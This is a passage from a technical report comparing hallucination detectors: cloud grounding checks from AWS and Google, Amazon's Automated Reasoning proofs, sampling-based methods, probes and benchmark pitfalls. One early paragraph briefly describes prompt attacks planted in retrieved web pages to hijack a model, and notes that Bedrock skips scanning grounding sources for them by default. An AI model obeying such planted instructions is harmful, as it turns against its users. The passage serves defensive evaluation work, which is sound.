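The same answer can score differently in the two tiers, so AWS advises customers to retest their thresholds before switching. A developer can also switch tiers by accident, because updating a guardrail through Amazon's API without specifying the tier returns it to Classic. The old thresholds then apply to Classic's scores.

The service can rate a long answer as relevant even when most of it isn't, because it processes text in chunks and treats the whole answer as relevant if any one chunk is. When an application displays text as the model writes it, the user can read an entire irrelevant answer before the service marks it.

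By default, Bedrock's other filters don't scan text that the customer labels as a grounding source. This includes the filter for prompt attacks, which are instructions planted in a text to hijack the model. A retrieved web page is an obvious place to plant them. The customer has to give a source a second label to have the other filters scan it.

### Google: check grounding

Google's check grounding API is part of Agent Search, which Google called Vertex AI Search until April 2026. The check became generally available in May 2024, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Search release notes*, which mention no plan to withdraw it in entries up to August 2026.

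The customer sends Google an answer and a set of passages, which Google calls facts. The check also considers any details attached to a passage, such as its author or title. In an example from Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, a passage attributed to Wikipedia states that Toronto is the capital of Ontario. The claim that Wikipedia cites this is grounded, but attributing it to the Government of Ontario is less well grounded. Google doesn't ask for the user's question, so its check can't assess relevance as Amazon's does.

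The service treats each sentence as one claim and cites the passages that support it. A sentence that is partly wrong counts as ungrounded. Google's example is "Google was founded by Larry Page and Sergey Brin in 1975", where only the year is wrong. The overall support score, from 0 to 1, is roughly the share of claims that the passages support. An answer that correctly names the director of *Titanic* but says the film starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet scores 0.54. The sentence about the cast gets no citation, even though Winslet was in the film.

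Because the score behaves like an average, customers who want to catch single errors in long answers can use the separate score for each claim, which Google fully released in April 2025. They can also change the citation threshold (0.6 by default), which sets how strong the support must be before the service cites a passage.

The service itself identifies sentences that need no support, such as "Here is what I found," and returns no citations for them. If it misclassified a factual statement as one of these, the statement would go unchecked, although the response marks each skipped sentence.

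Citations also need checking. In one of Google's examples, the claim that *Titanic* came out in 1997 has a citation to a passage about the ship and its sinking in 1912. The release date isn't in that passage but in the other one in the request. A user who followed the citation would find no support for the claim, though the error may be in the documentation rather than in the service's real output.

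A missing citation doesn't show whether the passages contradict the claim or don't mention it. In 2024 Google had an experimental feature that listed contradicting passages, but the current guide doesn't describe this output. Google's check takes under half a second, so a chatbot can run it on every answer.

### Length limits and missing error rates

The three services accept very different amounts of text in a single request:

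| | Microsoft | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text | 55,000 characters | 100,000 characters | 200 passages of up to 10,000 characters each |
| Answer | 7,500 characters | 5,000 characters | 4,096 words and full stops |
| Question | 3 words to 7,500 characters | 1,000 characters | Not sent |

Amazon's limit of 5,000 characters is roughly 800 words of English. A company that generates longer reports would have to check them in pieces, which can separate a sentence from the context it needs.

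None of the three guides gives an error rate, so customers can't use them to decide which service misses fewer fabrications. Customers have to test the services themselves on answers that people have labelled, or rely on tests by outsiders.

### Automated Reasoning: from a policy to a proof

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, generally available since August 2025, are meant for documents that set rules, such as leave, refund or mortgage policies. A hallucination here is an answer that breaks the company's rules or doesn't follow from them.

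The customer first uploads a policy document, and language models turn it into variables and rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* uses a leave policy as an example. Its variables record whether the employee is full-time, how many months they have worked and whether they are eligible for parental leave. One rule connects them:

(isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12) → eligibleForParentalLeave

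In words, a full-time employee who has worked for more than 12 months is eligible. AWS scores how much of the document the rules cover and how faithfully they represent it, and links each rule to the statements behind it. The customer's staff can then correct the rules and test them on sample questions. This can be a lot of work. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a paper on the method, An, Bayless and colleagues report that a 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

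When the chatbot answers a question, several language models independently translate the exchange into logic. Suppose an employee writes that they work full-time and have been at the company for 18 months, then asks whether they can take parental leave. If the chatbot says yes, the premises are isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18, and the claim is eligibleForParentalLeave = true.

The translation then goes to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. The solver looks for a case in which the rules and premises hold but the claim is false. Here the rule forces eligibility to be true, so no such case exists, and the claim is proved. With R for the rules, P for the premises and C for the claim, the main results are:

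- **Valid:** R, P and not-C cannot all be true.
- **Invalid:** R, P and C cannot all be true.
- **Satisfiable:** the claim could be true or false, and the service returns an example of each.
- **Impossible:** R and P already contradict each other, or one of them contradicts itself.

Applied to the leave rule, these definitions give:

| Employee | Chatbot's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months | "You are eligible" | Valid |
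| Full-time, 18 months | "You are not eligible" | Invalid |
| 18 months, hours not stated | "You are eligible" | Satisfiable |
| Full-time, 3 months | "You are eligible" | Satisfiable |

The last result is satisfiable because the rule gives one way of being eligible without excluding others, so somebody with three months' service could qualify for another reason. It looks wrong because people who read a staff handbook usually assume the "only if". AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* presents a nearly identical case as invalid, but the policy would need the reverse rule to produce that result: anyone eligible must be full-time and have more than 12 months' service. A company that blocked invalid answers but showed satisfiable ones with a caveat, one of the options AWS suggests, would still show this error.

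The service returns "translation ambiguous" when too few of the models agree on what the exchange means. This can happen if a user asks "Can they take leave?" without making clear who "they" are. The customer sets the required level of agreement. In An and colleagues' system, all three models must agree by default.

Because the solver considers every case the rules allow, it can find possibilities that a language model dismisses. An and colleagues give the example of a senior with $35.40 who wants to visit a park in the low season. The ordinary senior price is $35.75, and the chatbot answers that the money isn't enough. The park also sells discounted credits, but using them reduces the senior discount. Two Claude models from 2025, acting as judges, rejected the credits as a worse deal and accepted the chatbot's answer. The solver found that buying $15 of credits for $9 lowers the total to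 $35.34, which the senior can afford.

According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checks work only in US English and need the complete answer before they start. They report problems but don't block anything, so the customer's own software has to decide what to do with the result. An and colleagues measured an average delay of 5 to 15 seconds, which users of a live chatbot would notice.

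### A sound proof from a wrong translation

The solver's proof covers only the formulas it receives. Language models write those formulas, both when they turn the document into rules and when they translate each answer. AWS acknowledges that the translation may contain errors.

Suppose an employee has worked for 18 weeks and the chatbot wrongly tells them they are eligible. If the models mistakenly record tenureMonths = 18, the solver will prove the answer valid, even though its logic is correct. Agreement between the models makes this error less likely but can't rule it out, because all three may misread the sentence in the same way. AWS says that the descriptions of the variables matter most for accuracy. With a description such as "How long the employee has worked", a model may not record "2 years" correctly. A better description gives the unit and explains that 2 years means 24 months.

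Errors in the rules are harder to notice because they affect every later answer. An and colleagues found one when they translated Ryanair's refund policy. The policy starts with a general statement that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and later lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to board. The translation turned the general statement and the exception into separate, unlinked rules. When a chatbot correctly said that a passenger denied boarding could get a refund, the service returned "impossible" because one rule allowed the refund and the other prohibited it. The translated rules did conflict, but a human reader of the policy would have understood that the exception takes priority.

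Some policies are also unclear to people. Ryanair's policy offers a possible refund after a delay of at least five hours, but it doesn't make clear whether a passenger who took the delayed flight can still claim one. Translation can't settle that, so someone at the company has to decide what the rule means.

A valid result also covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine, the service may find the statement valid. It will probably list the fake note as untranslated text, but a customer's software could easily miss that if it reads only the verdict.

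Other systems that combine language models with formal checks have the same weakness. *CPUNeSy* (2026), a paper on one such system, warns that a model can misread a contract or clinical note even when the inference that follows passes verification.

In June 2026 Amazon added tools that revise a policy automatically (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). One identifies the changes a policy needs to pass the customer's tests, and another rewrites variable descriptions to reduce ambiguity. These tools should save time, but if software has adjusted a policy until it passes a set of tests, the customer needs new tests to judge its accuracy.

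### What the 99% figure measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The company's launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), shortens this to "verification accuracy". Neither defines accuracy or names a test set. Even the longer wording refers to recognising correct answers, which does not mean that the service catches 99% of hallucinations.

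A few months later, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) published the first version of the research paper, reporting "soundness" above 99%. An and colleagues give the full results in the later version. They started with 391 questions and answers about 59 documents from the existing ConditionalQA dataset. Of these, 377 had correct answers and 14 were unanswerable from the document. They made another 172 bad examples by altering correct answers, for instance by removing a necessary condition or changing a yes to a no. They ran all 563 examples three times, for 1,689 decisions, using rules that no person had reviewed.

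The service approved 10 bad answers. Soundness is the share of all decisions that were not wrongful approvals:

soundness = 1 − 10 / 1,689 = 99.4%

An and colleagues also report a "recall" of 14.9%, by which they mean the share of correct answers that the service approved (169 of 1,131). A detector's recall is usually the share of bad answers it flags. If anything short of "valid" counts as a flag, the service flagged 98.2% of the bad answers and missed 1.8%, but it also flagged 85.1% of the good ones. Its overall accuracy was 42%.

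Soundness is a weak measure on its own, as An and colleagues recognise. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%. The score also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If only one answer in a hundred were wrong, a checker that approved everything would score 99%.

Amazon's advertised figure of "up to 99% accuracy" predates the paper and may rest on another test, so its source is unclear. Of the measures in the paper, only soundness reaches 99%. When the service approved an answer, it was right 94.4% of the time, but it recognised only about one in seven correct answers. The advertised figure is therefore a misleading description of how well the service detects correct responses.

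The low miss rate is still valuable where a wrong approval does serious harm. If a chatbot got 20 of its 1,000 answers wrong and the service performed as it did in the test, the service would approve about 146 answers, and on average fewer than one of them would be wrong. The other 834 correct answers would have to be revised, reviewed by a person or shown without approval. An and colleagues regard these as deferrals rather than failures, because the solver's feedback can help a model improve its answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. However, the service itself judged the revised answers, so the increase doesn't show that all the approved answers were right.

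An and colleagues compared the service with other detectors on the same examples. Converted to this report's measures, their results include:

| Method | Bad answers missed | Good answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning, three translations that must agree | 1.8% | 85.1% |
| Automated Reasoning, one translation | 4.8% | 72.0% |
| LLM judges, three that must agree | 5.4% | 67.6% |
| One LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | 8.8% | 45.0% |
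| MiniCheck | 34.9% | 15.6% |

With a single translation, the logical method performs much like three ordinary judges. Most of its advantage over them comes from requiring three translations to agree, which reduces misses but flags more good answers. The test doesn't show whether a judge with equally strict instructions could do as well, though such a judge still wouldn't produce a proof that an auditor could inspect.

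Nearly all the researchers work at AWS, and their altered version of the dataset is not public. They acknowledge that mechanically altered answers may not resemble the mistakes language models make. A chatbot is more likely to misstate a minor condition than to reverse its whole answer, so the miss rate in real use could be higher.

Human review of the rules improved the results in the Ryanair case. Before review, the service approved 2 of 18 bad answers and 11 of 44 good ones. After several hours of review, it approved none of the bad answers and 20 of the good ones. About two-thirds of these test cases were not held out from the review, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions. Even if all of them had been held out, zero misses in 18 cases would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 15%.

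## Can fabrication be detected without a source document?

When there is no source document, a hallucination means a false statement. Suppose a guest asks a hotel's chatbot when the town's museum opened. The hotel's files don't mention the museum, so the model answers "1931" from what it learned in training. A groundedness detector has no passage to compare with that answer. Developers can instead look for signs that the model was guessing, or have software look the fact up.

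### Asking the same question again

A language model can answer the same question differently each time because it gives each possible next token a probability, and the software picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At 0 the software picks the most probable token, and at 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Repeated answers should agree on the museum's opening year if the training text often gave it, but the year will probably vary if the model has to guess.

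*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) turned this idea into a detector that needs only the model's text. The detector has the model generate a main answer at temperature 0 and 20 more at temperature 1, then compares each sentence of the main answer with each of the 20 samples. In one version, an NLI classifier estimates the probability that the sample contradicts the sentence. In another, a language model decides whether the sample supports the sentence, and the software records 0 for yes and 1 for no. The sentence's score is the average over all the samples. If 15 of the 20 samples don't support "The museum opened in 1931", the sentence scores 0.75.

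To test SelfCheckGPT, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers scored the detector by the area under its precision-recall curve, where random guessing would score 73.0 out of 100, matching the share of sentences with errors. The best version of SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4. A harder task left out passages that GPT-3 had invented entirely and counted only seriously wrong sentences as errors. On that task the detector scored 53.2, against 29.7 for random guessing.

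Checking a passage took 20 extra generations and, at the average length of eight sentences, 160 comparisons. With only four samples, the correlation with human ratings of whole passages fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.76. Checking against a source document worked better than repeated sampling. The correlation rose to 0.86 when the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article replaced the samples.

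### Semantic entropy

Repeated answers can differ in wording and still agree. "1931" and "It opened in 1931" mean the same thing as answers to the guest's question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Two answers belong in the same cluster if each entails the other in the context of the question. The semantic entropy of the question is then

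SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where the sum runs over the clusters and p(c) is the probability that an answer falls in cluster c. If the software has access to token probabilities, it can use them to estimate p(c). Otherwise it uses the share of sampled answers in each cluster, which worked about as well in the researchers' tests.

Suppose the hotel's software asks about the museum ten times. Seven answers say 1931, two say 1934 and one says 1928. The entropy is

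−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

in units called nats, because the logarithm is natural. Ten different years would give 2.30, the highest possible value for ten samples. Ten identical answers give 0, because p(c) is 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

The calculation doesn't use the true year. If the museum opened in 1925 and all ten answers are 1931, the entropy is 0, and the detector ranks this error as safer than the 7–2–1 split, in which most of the answers may be right. Changing the threshold can't help, because any threshold that flags ten identical wrong answers would also flag ten identical right ones.

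Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks, with ten samples per question. Its AUROC averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that treated every wording as a separate answer. Some of its mistakes came from how it grouped answers by meaning. For example, a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". The software counted these as two meanings and flagged a correct answer.

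Longer texts need an extra step, because a model asked twice for a biography may cover different facts in a different order. The researchers split GPT-4's biographies into single claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and averaged the entropy across each claim's questions.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method only for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. They explicitly exclude misconceptions that a model has learned from its training data and repeats consistently.

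### Wrong every time

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the main answer and 15 further samples all give the same wrong meaning. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, used a looser definition and found such errors were common. They tested two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on factual questions from three datasets, asking each question three times. Depending on the model and dataset, between 59% and 77% of the wrongly answered questions got the same wrong answer at least twice. In one of the paper's examples, a model answered all three times that Masahito Noto plays baseball, when the correct answer is football.

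Disagreement between samples detected these repeated errors about as well as chance, with an AUROC of 0.40 to 0.55. For errors that varied between samples, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95. Darshan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is partly circular, since they sorted the errors by agreement and then scored them by disagreement. When they measured variation in other ways, the gap in AUROC shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29, but it appeared for every model and dataset.

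A model that gives the same answer in two out of three tries may not give it ten times in a row, so a ten-sample check would probably miss a smaller share of errors than these figures suggest. Both models also date from 2024. Even so, models repeat errors too often for a company to treat agreement as proof that an answer is correct.

### Token probabilities

A check that takes less compute uses the token probabilities from a single answer. The software takes −ln p for each token, where p is the probability the model gave it, and averages the results. Perplexity is e raised to the power of that average, so it is higher when the model gave lower probabilities to the tokens in its answer.

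Suppose an answer has four tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 and, for the year, 0.20. The average of −ln p is 0.47 and the perplexity is 1.60. If the model adds 16 routine tokens at 0.95 each, the perplexity falls to 1.14, although the year is as doubtful as before. The software can use the least probable token instead of the average, but then one unusual word can cause a false alarm.

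These probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, which is only loosely related to whether the statement is true. A model may split the probability between "opened" and "was founded" while assigning nearly all of it to a single year. It may also give a common misconception a very high probability because the training text repeats it.

Another obstacle is that companies selling leading models often don't let customers see token probabilities, according to *ConfidenceBench* (2026). Manakul and colleagues tried running GPT-3's text through LLaMA, an open model, and averaging LLaMA's probabilities instead. This method scored 75.4 on their main test, barely above the chance level of 73.0, while GPT-3's own probabilities scored 83.2.

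### Stated confidence

Software can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. This works with any model, but the number is useful only if answers with higher numbers are right more often.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, measured this on samples of 500 questions. They sorted the answers into ten bands by stated confidence and found the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band. The calibration error is the average gap, with fuller bands counting for more. In the simplest version of the test, the model reasoned, answered and gave its confidence once:

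| Model and questions | Answers correct | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 26% | 64 points | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, HotpotQA | 56% | 32 points | 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini, HotpotQA | 62% | 12 points | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini, CoQA | 96% | 1 point | 0.68 |

HotpotQA questions require the model to combine several facts, while CoQA questions are easier and conversational. Calibration was worst where the model was most often wrong. Qwen3-4B kept stating high confidence even though it got about three in four questions wrong. Wang and Zhang suggest that a model's stated confidence may reflect a style of speaking learned in training rather than its real uncertainty.

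However, good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence can be used to detect fabrication well. On CoQA, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly but was a poor way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

A better prompt can make a model's confidence estimates more accurate. In one method, the model lists several candidate answers and a "none of the above" option, then assigns them probabilities that add up to 100%. This makes it compare alternatives instead of only justifying a single answer. On HotpotQA, the method reduced Qwen3-4B's calibration error from 64 points to 20, and averaging over five runs reduced it to 8.

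### Probes on internal activations

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, known as activations or a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the text. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training requires text in which someone has already marked the false parts. The software runs that text through the model, records the hidden states, and adjusts w and b until p is high for false tokens and low for the others. The model itself stays the same.

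In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details. They had open models write long, detailed answers on subjects such as science, biography and law. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each detail and labelled it as supported or not. They trained the probes for their two main models on about 25,000 labelled answers.

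A labelled phrase is often longer than the error inside it. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong, so the probe should not learn to flag "born". The researchers therefore shifted the emphasis during training from every token to only the highest-scoring token in each phrase. The probe runs while the model is writing and adds very little computation, so software can flag a name as soon as it appears.

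On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, the probes clearly outperformed measures of uncertainty:

| Method | AUROC | Recall at a 10% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy, adapted for long text | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% |

The adapters are small sets of extra weights inside the model, trained together with the probe. They improve detection but can change what the model writes, so the researchers recommend a training penalty that keeps its output close to the original model's.

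Even the best probe misses 28% of invented details at that setting. In an answer with 50 details, five of them invented, it would catch three or four and wrongly flag four or five of the others. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production use. In another experiment, their software stopped the model and declined to answer whenever a token's score crossed a threshold. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also blocked about half of the correct answers.

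The probes also target invented details, so they may miss a false connection between real details, such as a claim that two real scientists were married. The scores measure agreement with Claude's labels, which are imperfect. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50.

A customer who rents a closed model normally receives only its text, so they can't probe its hidden states. They could instead run the text through an open model with a probe attached. Obeso and colleagues tried this with five open models and typically lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. But all the probes did worse on text from larger models, possibly because that text contains true facts that smaller models never learned. Text from a leading closed model may therefore be especially hard to check, and their experiments didn't include any.

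### Looking it up

Search-based fact-checking uses search results in place of a source document. A language model splits the answer into claims and writes search queries for each, and an LLM judge compares the claims with the results. This can catch errors that a model repeats every time, because the evidence comes from outside the model. For example, even if a model's answers repeatedly identify Masahito Noto as a baseball player, a search should show that he played football. If the web contains the same misconception, the search will confirm the error.

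To test their labelling system, Obeso and colleagues paraphrased Wikipedia passages, inserted known errors into 100 of them, and had Claude 4 Sonnet check the details with web search. It caught 729 of the 904 errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. Fabrications about subjects too obscure for Wikipedia may be harder to check. Newer models may do better than Claude 4 Sonnet, which dates from 2025.

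Obscure facts also raise the risk of false alarms. The researchers treated "insufficient information" as a sign of fabrication when they prepared the training data for their probes. A hotel that used the same rule would flag the museum's correct opening year if no website mentioned it.

The main drawback of checking claims by search is the number of steps. Obeso and colleagues point out that one sentence can produce tens of claims, each needing several searches and language model calls. At ten claims per sentence and three searches per claim, a five-sentence answer would require 150 searches. That may be acceptable for a report due the next day, but it is too slow for a hotel guest waiting for an answer.

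### How word overlap flattered the detectors

To test a detector, researchers must first know which answers are wrong. Many have judged this automatically with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. The score is twice the length of that sequence divided by the total number of words in both texts. A common rule is to count any answer that scores below 0.3 as a hallucination.

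The rule fails easily. Suppose the question is who composed the music for the film *The Mission*, and the reference answer is "Ennio Morricone". The correct reply "The score for The Mission was composed by the Italian composer Ennio Morricone" has 13 words and shares only two with the reference, so it scores 4/15, or 0.27, and counts as a hallucination. The wrong reply "Ennio Rossi" scores 0.5 and counts as correct.

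*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) compared ROUGE with human judgement on 200 answers, chosen to represent cases where ROUGE and an LLM judge disagreed. Of the answers ROUGE marked as wrong, only 40% were wrong, compared with 74% for the judge. Choosing those cases makes ROUGE look worse than it would on ordinary answers. On the full datasets, with the judge's verdicts as the standard, ROUGE's precision was 63% for one model and 73% for the other.

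These mistakes can make a detector look better than it is. ROUGE penalises long answers even when they are correct, and several detectors also rate long answers as more likely to be fabricated. Their scores then agree because of length, which has little to do with whether an answer is true. Eigenscore, a detector that measures how much a model's hidden states vary between samples, had a correlation with answer length of 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral.

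Janiak and colleagues rescored six detectors using the LLM judge instead of ROUGE. The largest fall was for perplexity on Mistral's answers to one set of questions, where AUROC dropped from 0.85 to 0.58. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower score, but the fall is 31% of the original score. On Llama's answers, however, average scores for perplexity and semantic entropy rose by about 0.01. On Mistral's, semantic entropy fell from 0.78 to 0.71, but it was still the best of the six under the judge because Eigenscore, which had led under ROUGE, fell from 0.82 to 0.66.

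The comparison with answer length is more damaging because semantic entropy scored only slightly higher. When the prompts included example answers, semantic entropy averaged 0.77 on Llama, while the variation in length between samples scored 0.75. On Mistral, semantic entropy scored 0.73 and average length scored 0.71. A new detector should at least outperform these length measures by a clear margin.

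### Has the ranking of methods held?

In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy beat a simple probe by 0.79 to 0.69. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, reached the opposite result when they ran 16 detectors under the same conditions and had GPT-4o-mini label the answers. Their average AUROC scores on question answering include:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
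|---|---|---|
| Trained probe (SAPLMA) | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI version | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.59 |

The conditions favoured the probes, which were trained on other questions from the same datasets. In the 2024 study, a probe's performance fell when the test questions came from a different dataset, as they would for a company whose customers ask about new subjects. Li and colleagues also calculated semantic entropy from five samples per question instead of ten, which gives it less information. Even under these conditions, some methods that use hidden states did badly, including CCS, which trains without labels and scored only 0.56 on Llama-3.1-8B.

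Wang and Zhang tested a reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, on three sets of questions. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.75, while asking the model once for several candidate answers with probabilities reached 0.80 to 0.83. On the much smaller Qwen3-4B, semantic entropy did better than the candidate method for trivia questions, at 0.81 versus 0.75. This may be because stronger models vary less when they are wrong, which would make their errors harder for semantic entropy to catch, but Wang and Zhang didn't test this. GPT-5-mini is also only one reasoning model, and OpenAI has since released stronger ones.

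Combining signals may help. Wang and Zhang found that methods mixing stated confidence with agreement between samples did well in most of their tests. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines token probabilities with semantic entropy because each detects errors that the other misses, though errors that a model makes consistently and confidently remain difficult for both. A company that rents a closed model may choose a method by cost. The candidate method needs one request per question, while semantic entropy needed five in the same study, plus comparisons to sort the answers into clusters.

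## How often do hallucination detectors miss errors in research tests?

In recent tests, the better detectors missed from 6% to about a third of bad answers. Those that missed the fewest also tended to wrongly flag the most good answers. In most of the tests, which supply a source document, a hallucination is a statement that the document doesn't support. In the few tests without a source, it is a false statement.

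### TRIVIA+ and its results

One of the most thoroughly documented tests is TRIVIA+, which Chen and colleagues at Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University published in May 2026. They took questions and source documents from five existing collections covering web searches, Wikipedia, medical documents and passages that call for reasoning. A large commercial model from 2024 first answered the questions. Because their annotation budget was limited, the researchers kept only the questions where its answer shared almost no wording with the reference answer, expecting more errors there. They then put those questions to two smaller open models, Gemma 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Of the 3,224 answers, 1,123 contained an unsupported statement, though the researchers never asked the models to make mistakes.

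Eighteen trained annotators labelled the answers sentence by sentence. In the first round, two people labelled each answer, and others joined if the two disagreed. The researchers then used a statistical model to identify unreliable annotators, removed several of them, and had three people label each remaining answer.

Under the guidelines, a whole answer is bad if one sentence makes a claim that isn't in the article, even if the claim is true. In one example, an answer correctly describes Pete Docter as the chief creative officer of Pixar. The article quotes Docter but doesn't give that job title, so the correct label for the sentence is "not mentioned".

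The LLM judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The researchers also tried it with three worked examples in the prompt, then with a version of that prompt rewritten by Anthropic's prompt-improvement tool. SelfCheckGPT looked for disagreement among three sampled answers, which came from either Claude or a small GPT-4 model. The last detector was Mistral 7B, an open model the researchers fine-tuned on labelled answers. The false alarm rates below follow from their published precision, recall and accuracy.

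| Detector | Bad answers missed | Good answers flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 18% | 29% | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| LLM judge with examples | 15% | 32% | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| LLM judge with rewritten prompt | 17% | 34% | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT, Claude samples | 27% | 23% | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| SelfCheckGPT, GPT-4 samples | 17% | 47% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 23% | 30% | 0.58 | 0.66 |

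The plain judge had a recall of 0.82 and a precision of 0.60, so it missed nearly one bad answer in five, and two in five of its flags were wrong. Better prompts hardly helped. With examples, the judge caught a few more errors but raised more false alarms. None of the other detectors clearly beat the judge, even though the researchers chose the thresholds for SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model on the test answers, which makes those two detectors' results look better than they would be in use.

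The plain judge caught 83% of contradictions and 74% of additions, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The same judge performed differently on other sets of natural errors. On Dolly, a smaller collection of answers to web-search questions, its recall was only 0.66, so it missed about a third of the bad answers. On question answering from RAGTruth, its recall was 0.86, but its precision was 0.48.

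RAGTruth contains about 18,000 answers, according to *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). Six models wrote them while answering web questions, summarising news and turning structured data into text. Human labels distinguish conflicts with the source from baseless additions, and evident errors from subtle ones, according to *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026). *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that in question answering, the share of answers containing hallucinations ranges from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model.

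The judge wrongly flagged about 21% of good answers on RAGTruth, compared with 29% on TRIVIA+. Its precision on RAGTruth was still low because only about 18% of the RAGTruth answers in that test were bad, roughly half the share in TRIVIA+, so false alarms made up more of its flags.

### Natural and injected errors

HaluEval is another widely used test set. Half of its question-answering examples contain wrong answers that researchers asked ChatGPT to write. This is much cheaper than finding and labelling natural errors, but it can make a detector look almost perfect. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on HaluEval, its F1 was 0.996. The same method reached only 0.67 on RAGTruth and 0.66 on TRIVIA+.

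*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) reports a similar gap for detectors that use a model's internal activations. Their AUROC was essentially 1.0 on HaluEval, but their best F1 on RAGTruth was only 0.717. The two measures aren't directly comparable, though a perfect score on either is 1.0.

This is probably because a model leaves recognisable traces when it writes wrong answers on request. Chen and colleagues plotted the answers by their embeddings and found that HaluEval's bad answers were grouped apart from the good ones, while the natural errors in the other two sets were mixed in with the good answers. A trained detector could therefore score well on HaluEval by learning to recognise these traces, without comparing the answer with the source.

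The plain judge had no chance to learn those traces, and its results fit this explanation. Injected errors were far easier for the fine-tuned detector to catch but not much easier for the judge, whose balanced accuracy was 82% on HaluEval, about the same as on RAGTruth and only five points higher than on TRIVIA+.

Other injected errors are easier even for untrained judges. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six recent models could find invented facts without a source to check against. In one test set, HADTest, GPT-4o had inserted a single error into each bad answer. In the other, FAVABench, people had marked errors in answers by ChatGPT and Llama. All six models did much better on the inserted errors. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, for instance, had a balanced accuracy of 93% on HADTest and 68% on FAVABench. The two sets differ in other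 ways, so the injection may not explain the whole gap.

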